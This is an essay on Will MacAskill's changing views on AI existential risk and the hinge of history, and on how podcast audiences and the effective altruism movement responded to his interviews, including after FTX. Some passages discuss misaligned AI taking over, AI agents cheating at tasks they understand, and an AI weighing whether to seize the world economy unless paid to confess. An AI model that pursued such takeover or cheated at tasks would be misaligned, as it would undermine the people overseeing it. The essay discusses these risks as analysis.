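MacAskill had once given a lot of weight to the case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), but by 2020 he thought it fitted modern AI badly. The book came out just as deep learning was taking off and spends four pages on it. In the classic story, people give a command to an enormously powerful agent, which takes it literally and causes a disaster. Deep learning starts with a weak system and makes it stronger in stages, so developers can watch how it behaves and switch it off. Such systems are also good at learning concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what a cat is.

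A commenter called ofer replied that the main arguments still hold if deep learning produces systems that are extremely good at pursuing a given objective. If the systems end up pursuing something else, the danger could be even greater.

Researchers had already made newer arguments of this kind. Christiano expected many slightly misaligned systems to gain power gradually, until society was pursuing what it could measure instead of what it wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, worried that training could give a system goals of its own. For comparison, evolution selected humans for having children, but few people try to have as many as they can.

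MacAskill was uneasy that the arguments for AI threatening humanity's existence had changed while the conclusion had stayed the same, and he wanted more support for it than a few blog posts. Without a solid case, he said, it was still possible that AI would be as important as electricity or steel but not an existential threat. Wiblin thought it natural that people would get the details of such a large change wrong at first.

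MacAskill was largely right about literal commands, since current models usually work out what a user means. But an agent can understand a task and still cheat at it, so Gray Swan's results fit the newer worries better than the old one about literal commands.

### The hinge of history

MacAskill also doubted that the present is the most influential time there will ever be, an idea the philosopher Derek Parfit called the hinge of history. He set out his doubts in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and revised them a year later. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) measures influence by the expected good that someone could do by spending a given amount directly rather than investing it. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so longtermists should save unless today's opportunities are exceptional.

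He thinks that is unlikely. If 100 trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the million most influential, before looking at any evidence, is

1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million

Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A well-run trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and the arguments about AI are informal. Anyone who seems to be living at the hinge of history should suspect a mistake, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

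MacAskill also argues from history. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and thought slavery was natural. That person would have done more good by passing money on to us, and our successors will probably know better than we do.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so rapid growth has to end. Humanity also lives on just one planet for now, which makes it easier for a single person to influence everyone else. Considerations like these raised his estimate to between 0.1% and 1%.

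Ord preferred to treat the hinge as an event that could come at any time and becomes less likely the longer it doesn't happen. More than 5% of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so his method gives a starting probability of 5% to 10%. MacAskill objected that the result depends on where one starts counting, and that the method implies the hinge has probably already passed. Another commenter, Greg Lewis, warned that if nobody can ever be more than 1% confident, waiting for greater confidence means no generation will act. MacAskill agreed that a low probability could justify acting, but still wanted to save part of the money.

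Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that MacAskill tested the wrong claim. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will go on to settle the stars. Someone who knew it to be true would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction, whereas Parfit had in mind a time when that risk is urgent. Without the assumption, the calculation changes. Let *N* be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. The starting probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, which is very different from 1 divided by the average *N*. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, it is at least

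0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

For a future of a trillion trillion people, MacAskill's figure was one in a million trillion.

The evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 8,600 to raise the probability from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10. The starting probability is much higher if we count centuries instead of people, as the commenter William Kiely did. If this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential of those that remain, so a 10% chance of extinction this century gives a starting probability of at least 10%.

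MacAskill replied to Kiely that he cared about the futures in which humanity survives and becomes vast, since those matter most to a longtermist. Focusing on those futures is a reasonable way to decide whether to save. But it means the hinge argument can't support his estimate of existential risk, and he told Wiblin that he didn't intend it to.

Mogensen also finds the argument from the past unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to treat changing a society's values in 1600 as direct spending. Without a clear line between the two, it is hard to say whether people's influence has been rising.

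### Does it matter whether the risk is 1% or 50%?

MacAskill compared choosing between a 1% and a 20% risk of an AI catastrophe to choosing between a $50 and a $200 carbon tax. He said society was so far below either level that the difference hardly mattered.

That is a good argument for spending more when almost nobody is spending anything. The earlier comparison with bed nets assumed that $1 billion of safety work prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. On that assumption, and counting only the 8 billion people now alive, saving a life costs $1,250 if the risk is 1% and $25 if it is 50%, both less than saving a life with bed nets.

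Delaying AI is different because the delay itself does great harm. Suppose a one-year delay removes a tenth of the risk, but 20 million people die whom AI would have saved through better medicine.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the delay | Lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 20 million |
| 2.5% | 20 million | 20 million |
| 50% | 400 million | 20 million |

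Even on a longtermist view, which gives great weight to future people, a 1% risk may not justify the delay, because the delay could create existential risks too. If it removed a tenth of the original risk but added 0.2 percentage points by letting a less careful developer take the lead, it would do more harm than good at an original risk of 1%, since it would remove only 0.1 points. It would be worthwhile at 50%, where it would remove 5 points. The number of future people doesn't affect this comparison, because it raises the stakes of both risks equally.

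MacAskill conceded part of this in 2019. He wrote that a lower risk made other options more competitive for longtermists, especially investing for later, building the movement, and broader work such as preventing war. He told Wiblin and Harris that it would be very bad for effective altruism to stake everything on AI arriving soon.

### What MacAskill kept and what he dropped

MacAskill still emphasized war in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The critique *My take on What We Owe the Future* puts the chance of takeover by misaligned AI this century at 35%, says that little of that risk depends on a war between great powers, and faults the book for suggesting otherwise.

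By 2025 MacAskill was no longer sceptical about a takeoff. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and even more seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, the Manhattan Project would have gone from its start to the bombing of Hiroshima in about three months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. He now recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, and whether that is worth the sacrifices involved depends on the size of the risk.

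He also largely withdrew his case against the hinge of history. He thinks the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He had come to trust arguments about how things work more than long-run trends, because people who reasoned that way had been right about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He admitted that he had tracked their predictions only informally, and it is easy to remember the successes of people one knows. In 2019 he had expected superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, to estimate the risk about as low as he did. In 2025 he said that they did not share many of his new views.

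MacAskill is still concerned about who controls AI. In March 2026, Harris (2026) interviewed him for *EA, AI, and the End of Work*, and they again discussed concentrated AI power. He also still thinks that avoiding disaster is not enough. In January 2020, he told Wiblin that he expected the future to be good but to achieve almost none of the value of the best possible one. In November 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*, he argued that improving the future deserves as much priority as preventing catastrophe.

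He now gives misaligned AI much more attention. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in February, he proposed training AIs to be risk-averse and paying them to reveal that they are misaligned. An AI that values every dollar equally and has an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars would want at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt. A risk-averse AI would accept far less. The AI would have to believe that people would honor the deal and that the offer was not another test.

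The published summary of that interview gives no probability of takeover. But if transformative AI now has, say, an 80% chance of arriving this century, MacAskill's old estimate of less than 1% would mean that its arrival has less than a 1 in 80 chance of ending in catastrophe. He probably thinks the risk is higher than that, since he wants to pay AIs to confess.

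## How listeners responded

It is harder to find out what listeners thought of MacAskill's forecasts than to check the forecasts. He and Fridman discuss some hostile comments in the episode, but people had written those about MacAskill's earlier interview with the comedian and podcaster Joe Rogan, so they don't show what Fridman's audience thought. *Effective altruism*'s website lists the Rogan interview as *Will MacAskill on the Joe Rogan Experience podcast* (2017), under 14 March 2017.

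### The comments on the Rogan interview

Fridman had enjoyed MacAskill's conversation with Rogan and could not see why right-leaning viewers on YouTube seemed to dislike MacAskill. On his own podcast, he guessed that the reason was political, since the divide between left and right in the United States had become a caricature and viewers had perhaps pigeonholed MacAskill on one side. He did not say how many negative comments there were, and at one point called them a "small amount of hate".

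MacAskill was glad that effective altruism had stayed fairly clear of party politics, and said that its members held a range of political views. He instead attributed the reaction to admirers of Ayn Rand, who objected to promoting altruism at all, and to a feeling that effective altruism was "unmanly", which he thought was behind a lot of the criticism. The two explanations overlap, since most of Rand's followers are on the right. But if MacAskill is correct, Rogan's viewers might have responded just as badly to a conservative guest who asked them to give away a tenth of their income.

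Fridman sympathized somewhat, because people had decided he was a "beta", or weak man, for preferring *Scent of a Woman* to the action film *John Wick*. He considered altruism thoroughly manly. MacAskill said he struggled even to understand the complaint, since he only wanted to know whether an action was right or wrong.

Fridman also disliked what he called social signalling on the left, and asked whether MacAskill would do the same things if nobody knew his name. MacAskill thought he would. He said fame had brought him insults from strangers, and his ideal life would be to sit in a library solving logic puzzles. When he and Ord set up Giving What We Can, he expected it to damage his academic career. The early publicity went to Ord. By MacAskill's account, the story of Ord's pledge was the most popular news story of the day, and it was the most popular again when it was repeated a year later.

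Either man's impression of the comments would be hard to check now. Rogan moved his show to Spotify, and a huge number of old episodes disappeared from YouTube, according to Esquire's *The Best 'Joe Rogan Experience' Podcast Episodes*. MacAskill's full interview was one of them, and its comments disappeared with it.

### Fridman's own audience

There seems to be no systematic record of how people responded to the Fridman episode. Nobody appears to have published a dated view count, an analysis of the YouTube comments or a survey of listeners. A few comments would not show how listeners in general responded, because people who comment are seldom typical of those who listen.

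One exchange suggests that the episode made little impression on some of the people most likely to care about it. In July 2021 Aaron Gertler, whose job was to help people get involved in effective altruism, wrote a forum post about MacAskill's interviews with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, titled *The most successful EA podcast of all time* (Gertler, 2021). A reader called Arepo commented that Fridman's audience might be just as interested, and that it would be great if he interviewed someone like MacAskill, Ord or Bostrom. Another reader replied with a link to the MacAskill episode, by then 15 months old. "Dunno how I missed that!" Arepo wrote. A third reader pointed out that Fridman had interviewed Bostrom in the same month as MacAskill.

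Arepo also estimated that Fridman's viewership had grown roughly fivefold since then, based on the view counts of a number of his YouTube videos. The real growth may have been larger, because older videos have had longer to collect views. If the estimate is roughly right, MacAskill appeared on the show while it was still fairly small.

### Who names which podcast

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the form people fill in when they join Giving What We Can. About 800 of them had said they found the organisation partly through a podcast, and 123 of those said which one. Gertler reports that 107 of the 123 (87%) named Harris.

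He assumed that the other 700 or so would have split the same way, which gives about 600 more people. Another 500 had mentioned Harris somewhere on the form before it offered "podcast" as an answer. The total is roughly 1,200, about half of whom took the full pledge and half a trial version. MacAskill told Fridman that in the early days he valued each pledge at about $100,000 over the member's lifetime, so 600 full pledges would be worth around $60 million if people kept them.

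These numbers overstate Harris's influence if people who had heard him recommend the pledge were more likely to remember where they heard of it. Respondents ticked 1.8 sources on average, so a podcast was often not the only one. One of Harris's listeners commented on Gertler's post that he had already decided to give more, and found the first MacAskill episode by searching for something like "effective charities". Another had signed up because of Harris's interview with Ord.

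MacAskill had also appeared on The Tim Ferriss Show (2015), which had a larger audience than Harris's, but Gertler could trace only 8 referrals to it. He thought even that number was respectable, because Giving What We Can began asking people where they had heard of it more than a year after the episode.

Gertler gives no figure for Fridman. At most 16 of the 123 can have named him, since the rest named Harris. Scaling that up as Gertler did would give about 100 of the 800. The true number is probably much smaller. But the form had no "podcast" option until October 2020, six months after the Fridman episode, and people who act on an interview may well do so within days. The episode's show notes linked to GiveWell and 80,000 Hours but not to Giving What We Can. A listener who followed the GiveWell link and gave $1,000 for bed nets would not appear in Gertler's data.

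Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked people where they had first heard of effective altruism, and 1,912 answered. Podcasts accounted for 15.2% of those who got involved in 2020, and 59% of the podcast answers that gave details mentioned Sam Harris. If that share holds for the 2020 newcomers, about 9% of them first heard of effective altruism through Harris and about 6% through all other podcasts.

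By 2024, 136 people in the movement said they had first heard of it on a podcast. Half named Harris's show, *Making Sense*, and 9% named Ferriss's. *Rationally Speaking* and *The Ezra Klein Show* came next, and about seven people (5%) named the latter. Fridman's show ranked below all of these, so at most about seven people named it.

Surveys like this reach only people who are still involved. David Moss, who co-wrote the 2020 survey, commented under Gertler's post that Harris seemed to have recruited more than twice as many people as *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's 2015 book, and slightly more than half as many as Peter Singer. He warned against taking this at face value, because probably more than 60% of those who joined in 2015 had dropped out by 2020, which makes sources that recruited people more recently look better by comparison.

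### Why Harris had so much effect

Gertler's first reason is that Harris did what he was recommending. After his first conversation with MacAskill, in 2016, Harris pledged $3,500 a month to the Against Malaria Foundation. By the time he released the second, in late 2020, he had promised at least 10% of his income and 10% of the profits of Waking Up, his meditation app. He also spent several minutes urging listeners to consider giving, which carried weight because he runs no advertisements and seldom endorses anything. Ferriss has about five minutes of advertising in each episode, and his page for the MacAskill interview listed Giving What We Can as the 23rd link.

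Gertler also thought the second conversation was unusually good. Harris was friendly and already knew the main ideas, and the two men had planned the discussion as a series of short lessons for the app, so it moved through its topics in order.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, thought the audience mattered even more. He found it hard to imagine a better match, because Harris's listeners like philosophy, physics and arguments about consciousness, will consider strange or unpopular ideas, and resemble effective altruists demographically.

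Fridman's listeners were probably a good match too, since they had chosen a show about artificial intelligence and many had presumably just heard Bostrom on superintelligence. Fridman was friendly and called it "gutsy" to give away much of one's income. He knew less about effective altruism than Harris did. He had first come across it about two years earlier, through an MIT student group whose members a friend had described as "a bunch of eccentric characters".

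Fridman did not set an example for listeners as Harris had. He told MacAskill that he was "operating very close to zero dollars", and he made no pledge when he opened the episode. He named the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours when he introduced MacAskill, but did not ask listeners to support either. His sponsor, Cash App, would give $10 to FIRST, a charity that promotes robotics education, when a listener signed up with his code.

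If Todd is right, the Fridman episode should have done well for the size of its audience. If Gertler is right, it should have done about as well as Ferriss's. The small number of mentions of Fridman fits Gertler's explanation better, but Fridman's smaller audience and the missing six months could also explain it.

Repetition may matter as much as either. Fridman's listeners heard the case from MacAskill once, while Harris had MacAskill on twice, interviewed Ord, and occasionally mentioned his own donations in between. In *Sam Harris and Will MacAskill podcast transcript 2020*, which Gertler published, Harris says that GiveWell had received more than $500,000 from his listeners and expected as much again over the next year. He attributed this to "some passing comments". Hundreds of listeners had also taken the 10% pledge without his asking. The second conversation may explain some of the pledges,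 since it had been on the Waking Up app for a few weeks by then and those who pledged credited the app as well as the podcast. But it had not yet appeared on the podcast, and Harris traced the donations to his remarks there.

### Podcasts against Twitter

MacAskill had a theory about why a long interview should persuade people. He told Fridman that a tweet carries much less information than a conversation, which also conveys the speaker's tone and body language. For example, someone whose partner ends a text message with a full stop may wonder whether the partner is angry. A two-hour podcast leaves room for nuance and caveats, and he thought it was closer to the kind of communication humans evolved for.

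Fridman objected that books are also text, and they convey ideas perfectly well. He suspected that Twitter's problem was its speed and the way posts spread. MacAskill largely agreed, saying that people share what outrages them and that sober analysis doesn't spread as widely. He worried that podcasts might develop the same problem as they became more profitable.

MacAskill's own interviews support only part of this. A long conversation did let him make a case that would not fit in a tweet, and some of Harris's listeners changed what they did with their money. But Rogan and Ferriss also gave him plenty of time. Rogan's viewers still called him unmanly, and Ferriss's larger audience produced 8 known referrals. Length seems to help when listeners already trust the host and are willing to hear the guest out. It helps much less when they distrust the guest, as MacAskill found after 2022.

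### After FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors, and MacAskill had known him since 2012. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) quotes MacAskill's statement from that month that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he wrote. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

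This made Fridman's question about doing good in secret more serious. Harris had argued in 2020 that people should talk openly about their giving because it leads others to give, and his listeners' donations supported his claim. Bankman-Fried had shown that public generosity can also lead people to trust someone they shouldn't.

In the spring of 2024, Harris interviewed MacAskill about the collapse. A commenter called JWS summarised the interview in *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (AnonymousTurtle, 2024), a thread on an effective altruism forum, and described the reaction on Harris's subreddit as "overwhelmingly negative". Many people there thought the two men were still fooled by Bankman-Fried or were doing public relations for him.

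MacAskill had told Harris that he did not believe Bankman-Fried had been running a long con. He argued that a con man would be unlikely to court regulators and the press or attach himself to effective altruism. He blamed hubris and a reckless attitude to risk. He said that one piece of FTX's code looked like "really quite clear fraud", but several people on the forum still found him too charitable. Stuart Buck thought Harris could have been slightly more aggressive ("some level above zero") and asked why MacAskill had tried to help Bankman-Fried put several billion dollars into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. AnonymousTurtle replied that this would have been an investment, not a donation, and might have made Twitter more truthful.

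According to a comment under *Sam Harris podcast with Will McAskill on SBF and EA*, a second post about the episode, part of the anger came from a misunderstanding. When MacAskill asked why a fraudster would pretend to be an effective altruist, he meant that the movement was already unpopular, and that giving to puppies or Harvard would have earned more goodwill. Listeners who didn't know the movement's reputation thought he was asking why a crooked billionaire would pretend to be good, which seemed obvious to them. The conversation lasted about 80 minutes, so he had ample time to explain what he meant.

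Critics now saw Harris's friendliness and familiarity with the movement as softness, though Gertler had counted both as strengths in 2020. It is still hard to say how far opinion had moved among Harris's listeners as a whole. JWS noted that people who post on the subreddit are self-selected, and there is no similar account of what they thought of the earlier episodes. Giving What We Can had grown from just over 4,000 members when MacAskill spoke to Fridman to more than 9,000 by the 2024 interview, though some of the new members will have joined before the collapse. Podcasts have brought in a smaller share of people who joined the movement after 2022, but that could mean that other routes grew faster.

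Interviewers now expect MacAskill to account for Bankman-Fried. In November 2025, The Good Fight's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* listed Bankman-Fried's motives as a subject of his conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, along with the arguments for effective altruism and the danger from AI. When Harris had MacAskill back in March 2026, the episode's description listed the movement's "post-FTX recovery" first among its topics.
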